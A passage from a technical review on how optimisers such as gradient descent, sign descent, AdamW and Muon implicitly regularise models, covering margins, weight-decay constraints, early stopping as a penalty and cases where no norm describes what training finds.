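The point −d/λ minimises the loss, linearised at the current point, over the ball N(θ) ≤ 1/λ. Each step moves a fraction ηλ of the way towards −d/λ, which is the Frank–Wolfe method. The new point is a weighted average of two points in the ball, so a run that starts in the ball stays in it.

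For a convex loss, the run also approaches the lowest loss in the ball. Let θ* be the best point there and g the gradient at θ. In the limit of small steps, the loss changes at the rate −N*(g) − λgᵀθ. Since N(θ*) is at most 1/λ, N*(g) is at least −λgᵀθ*, and so

df/dt ≤ −λgᵀ(θ − θ*) ≤ −λ(f(θ) − f(θ*))

The excess loss therefore falls at least as fast as e^(−λt), so less than 1% of it remains after t = 5/λ. This bound is a small-step version of an inequality that Xie and Li prove for finite steps, and it applies to stopped runs. However, it compares the run with a constraint that the user has already set through λ, and does not show that stopping earlier acts like a stronger constraint.

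Stopping earlier does confine the parameters to a smaller ball. A run that starts at zero satisfies

N(θ(t)) ≤ (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

For small t, the right-hand side is close to t, the bound without weight decay. For large t, it is close to 1/λ. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, sign descent keeps every parameter below about 0.95 after 1,000 steps, below about 6.3 after 10,000 and below 10 at all times. In a short run, the number of steps limits the parameters far more than weight decay does.

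A norm constraint can have a very different effect from a ridge penalty. For the two correlated predictors, sign descent with λ = 1 ends at (1, 1), close to the ridge solution (1.03, 0.94). But when λ is 0.5 or less, the least-squares solution (2, 1) lies inside the box, so weight decay, unlike a ridge penalty, does not change the final solution.

For AdamW itself, Xie and Li prove a result only about the limit. If training on the full data set converges, with β₁ ≤ β₂ and non-increasing step sizes whose sum is infinite, then the final parameters satisfy the first-order optimality conditions for minimising the loss subject to ‖θ‖∞ ≤ 1/λ. If the loss is also convex, the final parameters minimise it under this constraint. The condition β₁ ≤ β₂ is needed, because Xie and Li give an example with β₁ > β₂ in which AdamW converges to a point that violates the constraint.

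They also bound the parameters at finite times, and the bound is close to 1/λ if β₁ = β₂ or if ηλ is much smaller than 1 − β₂. To test this, they trained a small two-layer transformer on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, for 12,800 passes with η ≈ 0.003 and λ equal to 1 or 2. The largest parameter stayed within 1/λ when β₁ and β₂ were both 0.99, both 0.999, or 0.9 and 0.95 respectively. It exceeded 1/λ with the default values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, for which 1 − β₂ is smaller than ηλ.

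Frank–Wolfe works for any norm, so the argument also covers exact Muon without momentum. Each weight matrix then has a spectral norm of at most 1/λ. *Muon as a Residual Connection* credits Sfyraki and Wang (2025) with the corresponding view of Muon run on random batches of data.

### Margins on separable data

Without weight decay, steepest descent on separable data maximises the margin in the norm that defines it, but the earlier proof covered only two classes and the exponential loss. With k classes, a linear classifier has a weight matrix W with one row per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the smallest difference, over all examples, between the score of the correct class and the score of any other class, after scaling W to norm 1.

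Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) prove in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* that steepest descent maximises this margin for the standard cross-entropy loss. Sign descent maximises it in the norm given by the largest absolute entry of W, and exact spectral descent maximises it in the spectral norm. Gronich and Vardi note that the paper also covers the versions with momentum, including Muon.

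The earlier proof used the fact that the dual norm of the exponential loss's gradient is at least γ times the loss, where γ is the largest margin. For cross-entropy, Fan and colleagues replace the loss in this inequality with G, the average probability that the model gives to the wrong classes. The ratio of G to the loss tends to 1 as the loss falls, so the rest of the argument still works.

If the step size falls like 1/√T, the margin after T steps is within order (log T + n)/√T of its maximum. For Adam without ε, the gap shrinks roughly like T^(−1/3). These rates apply to finite runs, but only after the model has classified all the training data correctly. They measure the distance to the end of the regularisation path, where λ is zero, so they don't show which penalised solution an earlier point of the run resembles.

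The limit depends on ε. Fan and colleagues' result, which leaves out ε, is that Adam maximises the margin in ‖·‖∞, while other researchers had shown that Adam with a positive ε maximises the Euclidean margin. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, Adam first moved towards the largest margin in ‖·‖∞ and turned towards the Euclidean one only when the gradients had become small compared with ε. Fan and colleagues consider the training time needed for this second phase unrealistic. The limit without ε is therefore the better guide for a run of ordinary length, even though every practical version of Adam has a positive ε.

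### Homogeneous networks

A network f(x; θ) is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its parameters by a > 0 multiplies its output by a^L:

f(x; aθ) = a^L f(x; θ)

A linear model has degree 1. A two-layer network without biases has degree 2 if its hidden units compute max(0, z), known as ReLU, and degree 3 if they compute max(0, z)². A skip connection that adds a layer's input unchanged to its output generally breaks the property, because the added term does not grow with the parameters. In a homogeneous network, the direction of θ determines the predicted labels, so we can again ask which direction has the largest margin. This is equivalent to the problem

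minimise ½N(θ)² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every i

For a linear model, this problem is convex, so every KKT point (a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions) is a solution. For a deeper network, a KKT point may be much worse than the best solution.

A diagonal network with a single example shows how much worse a KKT point can be. Suppose the inputs are (1, 2), the label is 1 and the output is u₁v₁ + 2u₂v₂. With the Euclidean norm, one KKT point has u₁ = v₁ = 1 and the other two weights at zero. Setting u₂ = v₂ = 0.71 and the others to zero gives the same output with half the sum of squares, and therefore twice the margin. The first point is not a local minimum, because moving a little weight to the second input reduces the sum of squares needed for the same output. The KKT conditions rule out most directions, but they do not guarantee a large margin.

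Gronich and Vardi prove that steepest descent with momentum, including Muon with exact orthogonalisation, converges to the direction of a KKT point in the corresponding norm. For Adam without ε and with β₁ ≤ β₂, the norm is ‖·‖∞. They study two-class problems in the limit of small steps on the full data set, and assume the following:

- The network is homogeneous and its output has a continuous gradient in the parameters, which excludes ReLU.
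- The direction of the parameters converges, and its margin is positive.
- The step size falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), but its total is infinite. For Adam, it must also never increase.

The step size has to fall because momentum averages past gradients. As the parameters grow, the loss of a deeper network becomes more sensitive to each step, so the gradient would otherwise shrink too quickly and older gradients would dominate the average. With a falling step size, the average eventually points in almost the same direction as the current gradient, but progress is slow. If the step size is t^(−0.8), doubling the distance travelled takes about 32 times as long.

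Gronich and Vardi tested the result on 2,048 handwritten digits, training two-layer networks to separate odd from even numbers until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Over ten random seeds, normalised gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest in ‖·‖∞, and Muon the largest in the spectral norm. ReLU networks behaved similarly, although the theory does not cover them. The experiment shows that the choice of method affects the margins, but it does not show how close each margin came to its maximum. They leave open whether the direction must converge for Adam and Muon.

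### When Muon turns into gradient descent

The spectral results assume exact orthogonalisation, whereas practical Muon uses a fixed number of Newton–Schulz rounds and a positive ε. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that, on separable two-class data, practical Muon instead converges to the direction that maximises the margin in the Frobenius norm, as gradient descent does.

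Near zero, the polynomial p(s) is close to 3.4445s, so five rounds multiply a tiny singular value by about 485. When the gradient G is also small compared with ε, dividing by its norm plus ε is nearly the same as dividing by ε. The whole update is then close to

−η(485/ε)G

This is a gradient descent step with an error of order ‖G‖², and the sum of these errors over the whole run is finite. Muon's parameters therefore stay within a bounded distance of those of gradient descent while both grow without limit, so they converge to the same direction.

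A problem with a single training example, of class 1, shows how the details matter. The input is a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 2 and 1, and the weights start at zero. The table gives the ratio of the first diagonal weight to the second in the limit.

| Method | Ratio of the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2 |
| Muon, exact orthogonalisation | 1 |
| Muon, five rounds, ε > 0 | 2 |
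| Muon, five rounds, ε = 0 | 0.62 |

When ε = 0, the ratio is 0.62 because the polynomial turns the larger singular value into 0.69 and the smaller one into 1.11. With a small positive ε, the ratio starts near this value and moves towards 2 only late in training. At the default ε of 10⁻⁷, the linear approximation requires gradients well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the theorem describes a stage that ordinary training is unlikely to reach.

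For logistic loss without momentum, the theorem also requires a tiny step size, at most about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ under the default settings if the largest input has Frobenius norm 1. This condition is probably stricter than necessary, since Muon approached the Frobenius direction in simulations with η = 0.05 and ε = 0.001.

The spectral limit returns if the orthogonalisation becomes more accurate during training. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu prove this for the exponential loss, with the polynomial 1.5s − 0.5s³, a step size proportional to 1/T at step T, and a number of rounds that grows like log T. Their schedule uses 35 rounds at step 1,000 and 63 at step 300,000, compared with Muon's usual five.

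### Noise from small batches

In practice, each step uses the gradient from a small random batch of data. For gradient descent, this noise averages out over many steps if the steps are small. For sign descent it doesn't, because the average of the signs is not the sign of the average. If a gradient entry has true value a and normal noise with standard deviation σ, the average sign is

erf(a/(σ√2)) ≈ 0.80a/σ when a is small compared with σ

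The average is 0.997 for a = 3σ, almost the same as without noise, but only 0.08 for a = 0.1σ. Noise therefore makes the average step roughly proportional to the gradient when the gradient is small compared with σ. ε does the same for tiny gradients, but noise can have this effect from the start of training.

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, study what this means for Muon when a two-layer linear network learns a target matrix. They assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and weights that start out aligned with the target, so that each singular value b of the product of the layers evolves separately towards its target c. With noise, they follow the average motion and assume that the noise is large and its variance proportional to the loss. After rescaling time, the equations are

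- db/dt = b(c − b) for gradient flow,
- db/dt = √b · sign(c − b) for Muon on the full data set,
- db/dt = √b · (c − b) for Muon with large noise.

Starting from b = 0.0001, the singular values reach half their targets at the following times. The time units differ between methods, so only the ratios are comparable.

| Method | Target 4 | Target 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2.65 | 9.21 | 3.5 |
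| Muon, full data set | 2.81 | 1.39 | 0.5 |
| Muon, large noise | 0.88 | 1.74 | 2.0 |

Stopping gradient flow early favours a low-rank solution, because the large singular values are learned while the small ones are still near zero. Muon without noise loses this preference, since all singular values grow at the same rate, but noise partly restores it. These equations describe stopped runs, but Jacobs and Burkholz do not give a corresponding penalty.

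They do identify a penalty at the end of training for noisy sign descent on diagonal networks with D weights per coefficient. As the starting weights approach zero, the average motion leads to the perfect fit with the smallest Σ|θᵢ|^(1 + 1/D). In the earlier example with inputs (1, 2) and outcome 5, a two-layer network then ends at (0.56, 2.22), compared with (1.67, 1.67) without noise and (0, 2.5) under gradient flow. The noise therefore only partly restores gradient flow's tendency towards sparse solutions.

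Experiments on larger models gave mixed support. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the effective rank of the matrix that determines attention rose by about 42% from the smallest batches to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or by 0.3% when the step size increased in proportion. The language model saw the same amount of text in every run, so larger batches meant fewer steps. With a fixed step size, larger batches therefore reduced elapsed time as well as noise.

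### Random and inverted singular values

Muon's success might suggest that the norm used in spectral descent leads to better solutions. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the exact treatment of the singular values matters. Their method Freon changes each singular value σ of the gradient to σ^(1 − 2c), up to scaling. It gives gradient descent at c = 0 and Muon at c = 1/2. For c above 1/2, the smallest singular values become the largest. Another method, Kaon, replaces the singular values with practically random numbers.

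They prove that steepest descent in any norm that depends only on singular values must preserve the order of those values. Kaon and Freon with c > 1/2 are therefore not steepest descent in any such norm. Yet in their experiments training GPT-2-type language models with tuned step sizes, both closely matched Muon's validation loss. The main comparison was averaged over three random seeds. The best values of c varied from batch to batch but lay between 1/2 and 1. Removing the largest 5% of singular values improved on gradient descent but did not match Muon.

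Shumaylov and colleagues attribute Muon's performance to step sizes instead. In a regression model with random features, gradient descent lowered the loss more than spectral descent did when both used the best size for every step. But the best size fluctuated widely for gradient descent and was nearly constant for spectral descent, so a fixed schedule is almost optimal for spectral descent.

These experiments measured validation loss, not the norms or margins of the trained weights, so they do not contradict the margin theorems. They weaken the argument that Muon works well because it favours a small spectral norm. Kaon also shows in practice how little one can learn from the distance travelled, because without weight decay its stopped runs lie in the same spectral ball as those of exact Muon.

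## What the equivalence says about trained neural networks

Much of the theory of regularisation describes the parameters that minimise a penalised loss, but in practice people use the parameters that a training run has reached. If the two nearly coincide, a theorem about penalised solutions also applies to trained models. For convex losses, this inference is sound for only some properties. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and for them the inference has firm support only when the weights stay close to their starting values.

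### Properties that carry over

Schölpple and colleagues turn the inference into a short proof for smooth convex losses. Let θ_λ minimise f(θ) + λ‖θ‖, where the norm is not squared. Gradient descent from zero lowers the training loss step by step. If we join the steps by straight lines, the loss equals f(θ_λ) at some time t. The stopped parameters are then at most twice as long as any others with the same training loss, so

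f(θ(t)) + λ‖θ(t)‖ ≤ f(θ_λ) + 2λ‖θ_λ‖

The stopped run's penalised loss is therefore at most λ‖θ_λ‖ above the minimum, so any bound on prediction error that holds for approximate minimisers also holds for the run. For least squares with kernels, the resulting rates are the best possible in many cases. Even if the factor of two grew slowly with the number of examples, the error would still converge to the lowest possible.

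A property carries over in this way if every near-minimiser has it. Training loss and approximate size qualify, and predictions often do. For ridge regression, if θ has a penalised loss that exceeds the minimum by δ, then

δ = (1/2n)‖X(θ − θ_λ)‖² + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_λ‖²

The average squared difference between the two sets of predictions is therefore at most 2δ, while the squared distance between the weights can be as large as 2δ/λ. If δ and λ are both 0.001, the predictions typically differ by at most 0.045, but the weights can be 1.4 apart. The bound on the predictions applies to the training inputs, and predictions can differ more for a new input that lies mainly in a direction the training data hardly cover.

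An early-stopped run can nearly minimise the lasso's penalised loss without producing any exact zeros, because replacing a zero in a lasso solution by 0.000001 barely changes that loss. Exponentiated gradient and diagonal networks, for example, produce weights that are tiny but not zero. A theorem that counts the nonzero coefficients of the lasso applies to such a run only after someone sets the small weights to zero.

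When the loss is not convex, the penalised problem and the training run can also reach different solutions. For example, suppose a single ReLU neuron with output max(0, wx) starts at w = −0.5 and trains on one example with x = 1 and y = 1. Its output is zero and stays zero for small changes in w, so the gradient is zero and w never changes. Yet for every λ below 0.8, the solution with the lowest penalised loss has a positive weight, which approaches the perfect fit w = 1 as λ falls towards zero. Gradient descent can miss this solution because it only reaches points downhill from its start.

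The earlier limit on the distance travelled, which grows like √t, does not depend on convexity, so it also holds for neural networks. Both the stopped run and the penalised solution at λ = 1/t therefore lie in a ball around the starting point. This does not show that the two networks are similar, because the ball can contain many different networks.

### Wide networks that stay near their start

The least-squares theory applies almost directly to a network whose outputs are nearly linear in its weights over the region that training explores. Let g(θ) list the network's outputs on the n training inputs, and let J be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights at θ₀. Close to the start,

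g(θ) ≈ g(θ₀) + J(θ − θ₀)

With squared-error loss, this is ordinary least squares with J in place of X, y − g(θ₀) in place of y, and the change in the weights as the unknown. The curvatures are the eigenvalues of JJᵀ/n. The matrix JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a weight change that raises one output also raises another. As before, stopping at time t resembles adding a penalty on ‖θ − θ₀‖² with λ = 1/t.

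Very wide networks can behave like this because no single weight has to move far. Suppose the output is the sum of m hidden units divided by √m. The gradient then has m entries of order 1/√m, so its length is of order 1, and a total movement of order 1 is enough to change the output substantially. If that movement is spread over 10,000 units, each weight changes by about 0.01 from an initial size of about 1, so the hidden units compute nearly the same features as before and J stays almost constant.

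The linear description is exact if training changes only the last layer. *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function* (2023) studies wide ReLU networks with a random, fixed first layer. It shows that gradient descent on the last layer, with squared-error loss and no penalty, regularises the learned function in the same way as a ridge penalty.

Width alone does not make a network nearly linear, because under some scalings of the initial weights and step sizes, very wide networks still change their features during training. In *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) argue that for these networks the penalty on ‖θ − θ₀‖² no longer matches training, even as the penalty's strength falls to zero.

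The argument resembles the one about steepest descent in a general norm. As λ falls to zero, the penalised solution tends to the perfect fit nearest to θ₀, and its displacement from θ₀ is a weighted sum of the rows of J at that fit. Gradient flow instead adds up small steps, each a weighted sum of the rows of J at the current parameters. If J changes along the way, the total is generally not a weighted sum of the rows of the final J, so the two end points differ.

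The diagonal network described earlier, trained on one example with inputs (1, 2) and outcome 5, shows how large the difference can be. The table gives its coefficients for three starting scales α.

| Starting scale α | End of training | Perfect fit with the smallest change in weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (0.99, 2.00) | (0.98, 2.01) |
| 1 | (0.66, 2.17) | (0.43, 2.28) |
| 0.1 | (0.08, 2.46) | (0.01, 2.50) |

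At α = 4, the weights hardly need to change and the linear theory is accurate. At α = 1, the two solutions predict 0.66 and 0.43 for the new input (1, 0), though both fit the training example perfectly. The difference between the predictions shrinks again for very small α, where both methods favour sparse coefficients.

A difference in weights does not always change the predictions. In the smallest example by Whittle and colleagues, the model predicts θ₁θ₂x and must fit the single point x = 1, y = 1. Training that starts at (θ₁, θ₂) = (1, 0) ends at about (1.27, 0.79), while the perfect fit nearest the starting point is about (1.38, 0.72). Since θ₁θ₂ = 1 in both cases, the predictions are the same for every x.

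### Outcomes that no norm describes

Another norm might describe what networks learn. For a product of two matrices, the natural candidate was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent started near zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm. But Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, give a problem in which training can make every norm grow without limit.

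The task is to fill in the top left entry of a 2 × 2 matrix W whose other entries should be 1, 1 and 0:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | unknown | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

The model writes W as a product of two or more matrices and trains all of them. Its starting matrices are balanced, meaning that neighbouring factors satisfy a condition that equalises their sizes. Gradient flow then never changes the sign of the determinant W₁₁W₂₂ − W₁₂W₂₁. If the determinant starts out positive, then

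W₁₁W₂₂ > W₁₂W₂₁

throughout training. As the loss falls, the right-hand side tends to 1 and W₂₂ tends to 0, so |W₁₁| has to grow without limit. With the loss equal to half the sum of squared errors, |W₁₁| is at least 5.2 when the loss reaches 0.01, and at least 69 at a loss of 0.0001. The perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm has W₁₁ = 0, as does the one with the smallest sum of squared entries.

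Under common random initialisations, the determinant is positive with probability one half, however small the starting weights are. The result does not require the bottom right entry to be exactly zero. If that entry should be 0.1, W₁₁ must end at 10 or more, whereas the nuclear norm is smallest when W₁₁ is 0.1. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss reaches zero covers only two factors and a start proportional to the identity matrix, but in their experiments the loss also approached zero with more factors and random starts.

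Stopping early keeps W₁₁ finite, but it does not restore the equivalence with a norm penalty. As W₁₁ grows, the smaller singular value shrinks and the matrix approaches rank one. Razin and Cohen therefore suggest that low rank describes the bias of gradient descent better than a small norm does, and they found a similar tendency in experiments with arrays of more than two dimensions.

In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) rule out far more than norms. They use a single ReLU neuron with output max(0, wᵀx) and three training examples with inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ) and outcomes 16, 18 and 0. Every w = (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fits these examples exactly for any γ.

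The weights start at zero, and the second weight rises at first. With γ > 0, the neuron is then active on the third example, whose outcome is zero, so the gradient pushes the third weight down. Later the second weight turns negative, the neuron becomes inactive on this example, and the third weight stops changing. It ends at 0 for γ = 0, near −0.04 for γ = 1 and near −0.21 for γ = 5.

Suppose that training always returned the perfect fit with the lowest value of some function R(w). The end points for different γ fit all these data sets perfectly, so R would have to be equal at all the end points. Rotating the inputs rotates the end points, and scaling the outcomes scales them. Vardi and Shamir combine these changes to link any two nonzero vectors in a chain along which R cannot change. R must therefore be constant everywhere except possibly at zero, so minimising it would not favour one nonzero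 perfect fit over another.

This rules out an exact description, but an approximate one can still be useful. At γ = 5, the norm of the trained weights is less than 0.1% above the smallest norm that gives a perfect fit. Vardi and Shamir also prove that whenever training from zero reaches a perfect fit, the norm of the weights is at most twice the smallest possible. The proof works for any activation function that never decreases, because gradient flow then never moves the weights further from any perfect fit, just as with a convex loss.

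They obtain a similar impossibility result for a network with one hidden ReLU neuron, which multiplies the neuron's output by a second trained weight. For this network, R can express only that the two layers have equal norms. The proof assumes that a certain limit exists and is negative, which they checked by simulation but did not prove.

Their results do not rule out penalties that depend on the data. But as they point out, such a penalty could be 0 at the trained weights and 1 everywhere else, which would match the outcome without explaining why training reached those weights.

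### Estimating the penalty from gradients

If theory cannot supply the penalty, one can try to measure it. Rudoler and colleagues applied the method they had tested on stopped least squares to neural networks as well. For a ridge penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², its estimate of the strength is

λ̂ = −θᵀ∇f(θ)/‖θ‖²

They also report what share of the squared length of the loss gradient the fitted penalty accounts for.

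The method for estimating penalty strengths from gradients was first tested on deep ReLU networks trained with known lasso and ridge penalties. It recovered both strengths accurately when they were moderate. Strong penalties pushed many weights so close to zero that the two penalties became hard to tell apart, and very weak ones had too little effect on the gradients to be estimated accurately.

For stopped least squares, a single estimated ridge strength fell over time, as predicted. However, the estimated penalty can fit the gradient closely overall and still be much too weak in one direction. For the two predictors with correlation 0.9, gradient flow at t = 1 gives λ̂ = 0.335, and this ridge penalty accounts for 99.5% of the squared gradient. The exact penalty is 0.33 in the steep direction but 0.95 in the flat one. Ridge regression with the estimated strength gives the coefficients (1.39,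 1.16), while the stopped solution is (1.32, 1.23).

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units during training, was the harder test. Analyses of linear models had linked it to a ridge penalty that adapts to the data. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 networks of different widths, depths and dropout rates on handwritten digits. Among the narrower networks, the estimated ridge strength rose sharply at high dropout rates, but the ridge penalty accounted for only a small part of the gradient.

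They then retrained ten networks that had been trained with dropout, starting each from the same initial weights as before and replacing dropout with the estimated penalty. The median test accuracies were as follows.

| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dropout | 98.35% |
| Neither dropout nor a penalty | 97.86% |
| Estimated ridge penalty | 97.85% |

The estimated penalty therefore reproduced none of the benefit, because it was too small. The estimates were around 10⁻⁹, and a penalty that weak would shrink the weights by less than 0.1% even over the longest run in the study.

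The method also requires the loss gradient to be nonzero when training stops. If a run reaches a perfect fit, the loss gradient is zero, so the estimated penalty is zero too, even if training was strongly biased towards that fit over all others. Because the estimate measures what keeps the weights from fitting the data better, it is better suited to studying early stopping than to studying which perfect fit training reaches.

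### A penalty on the length of the path

Whittle and colleagues look for a penalty that does not disturb training even when features change. Their practical proposal, arc ridge, penalises the squared length L² of the path that the weights have travelled. In the convention used for ridge regression, the objective is f(θ) + (λ/2)L². One more small step of length ε lowers the loss by ε‖∇f‖ and raises the penalty by ελL. Training therefore continues along its usual path until

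‖∇f(θ)‖ = λL

and halts there. Under exact gradient flow, this is early stopping with a particular rule for when to stop.

The formal result assumes more parameters than examples, smooth activation functions and a loss that is strictly convex in the network's outputs. The singular values of J must also stay between two positive limits near the perfect fits and along the whole path. Whittle and colleagues checked this last condition in small networks with 16 training examples, at widths from 64 to 16,384.

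Ridge regression has a similar condition, −∇f(θ) = λ(θ − θ₀), which fixes both the direction and the length of the gradient. The arc ridge condition fixes only the gradient's length, and it uses the length of the path instead of the straight-line distance from θ₀. The two conditions agree when there is one parameter. For the two correlated predictors, arc ridge with λ of about 0.34 stops gradient flow at t = 1, at a point that is not on the ridge path.

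The rule needs no validation data if the noise variance σ² is known, since Whittle and colleagues suggest setting λ = σ²/n. But the best λ for ridge regression is σ²/(nτ²), where τ² is the variance of the true parameters, so their choice amounts to assuming τ² = 1. The rule can also stop training on a plateau, where the gradient is small but much of the signal is still unlearned. Diagonal networks with tiny starting weights spend most of their training on such plateaus.

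A norm gives a value to every set of weights, including those that training never visits, so it can be used to make a testable prediction about which of two perfect fits training will reach. Path length has a value only once there is a path, and it is compatible with any path. In the matrix problem of Razin and Cohen, arc ridge would follow the missing entry as it grows and determine where the growth ends, but it cannot explain why the entry grows.

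Whittle and colleagues also define a penalty, geodesic ridge, that has values away from the training path. It measures the length of the shortest route from θ₀ within a curved surface, made up of the points from which gradient flow ends at the same solution as it does from θ₀. This surface contains only one perfect fit, the one that training finds, so the penalty selects that fit because its definition already includes it. Vardi and Shamir's penalty, which takes the values 0 and 1, is an extreme case of the same problem.

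### Training length in large language models

No theorem described so far covers a large language model trained by AdamW or Muon. Most results linking these optimisers to norm penalties concern training that never ends. Developers also typically train language models on most of their text only once, whereas the least-squares theory assumes that every step uses the whole data set.

Suppose that each step uses one new example, with a small constant step size η. On average, the parameters still cover a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of the distance to their true values in a direction with curvature s, where s now describes the whole population. If we count only the noise in the outcomes, the variance of the parameter in this direction is

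(ησ²/2)(1 − e^(−2st))

When each example is used only once, the variance never exceeds ησ²/2, however long training lasts. When a fixed data set is reused, the variance at convergence is σ²/(ns), which can be very large in flat directions, where s is small. For s = 0.001, σ = 1, η = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, one pass takes an elapsed time of 100 and gives a variance of 0.0009. Gradient descent that reuses the same examples has the same variance at that time, but its variance rises to 0.1 if training continues to convergence.

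In such a direction, a single pass has the same effect as early stopping, because the data run out before the model can fit the noise. Training on more new text would still reduce the expected error, so training stops because the text or computing budget runs out, not because the model has begun to overfit. The length of training then mainly determines how much the model has yet to learn. The usual trade-off between bias and variance returns when developers repeat the text many times. Applying this to language models is an analogy, since their features change during training and their loss is not quadratic.

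The interaction between weight decay and training length is partly arithmetic. With decoupled weight decay, each step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − ηλ, so after an elapsed time t the starting weights contribute a fraction e^(−λt) of their original values. This holds for any optimiser. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, that fraction is about 74% after 10,000 steps and about 5% after 100,000. Early updates fade at the same rate.

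For least squares trained from zero, the fraction fitted in directions whose curvature s is much smaller than λ is close to s(1 − e^(−λt))/λ, which contains the same factor as the earlier bound on the norm under weight decay. Training length therefore provides most of the regularisation when λt is well below 1, and weight decay provides most of it when λt is well above 1. In the example, λt rises from 0.3 at 10,000 steps to 3 at 100,000, so a value of λ that works well in short trial runs can have a very different effect in the full run.

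It is less clear whether this still amounts to a penalty in a language model, because many of the weight matrices feed into normalisation layers, which cancel any change in the overall scale of their input. Halving such a matrix can leave every prediction unchanged, so a smaller norm does not mean a simpler function. Halving it can also double its gradient, so under gradient descent, weight decay mainly affects how much the matrix's direction changes at each step.

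The link with a penalty is more plausible for fine-tuning, which continues training from pretrained weights θ₀. Such runs are usually short and use small steps, so the weights stay close to θ₀, as they would under a penalty on ‖θ − θ₀‖². Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero instead, but it has little effect in a short run. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, it shrinks the pretrained weights by only 0.3% in 3,000 steps. Even if the weights stay close to θ₀, the linear theory may not apply, because J may still change during training.

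Whittle and colleagues compared three penalties by fine-tuning ResNet18, an image network, to estimate people's ages from photographs, and DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict the scores of Yelp reviews. Each run combined early stopping with a penalty on ‖θ‖², ‖θ − θ₀‖² or the squared path length (arc ridge). All three penalties gave similar test errors at low strengths, but at high strengths the errors rose sharply under the first two and only mildly under arc ridge.

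Whittle and colleagues attribute the sharp rise to changes in the weights that damage the pretrained features without affecting the training loss. The experiments do not isolate this cause, because equal values of λ need not restrict training equally under different penalties. Comparing the models at equal training loss would be a better test. The experiments also had only three runs per setting for the images and two for the reviews. The agreement at low strengths suggests that the choice among these penalties matters little once early stopping is in use.

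Direct measurements in large language models are still missing. Rudoler and colleagues leave them to future work because such models are trained in several stages with different data and objectives, and usually combine explicit penalties with many changes to the architecture and the optimiser. To attribute a measured penalty to training length, researchers would have to vary only that length. A model's published weights are not enough, because the method also requires the training data, the objective and sometimes the state of the optimiser.
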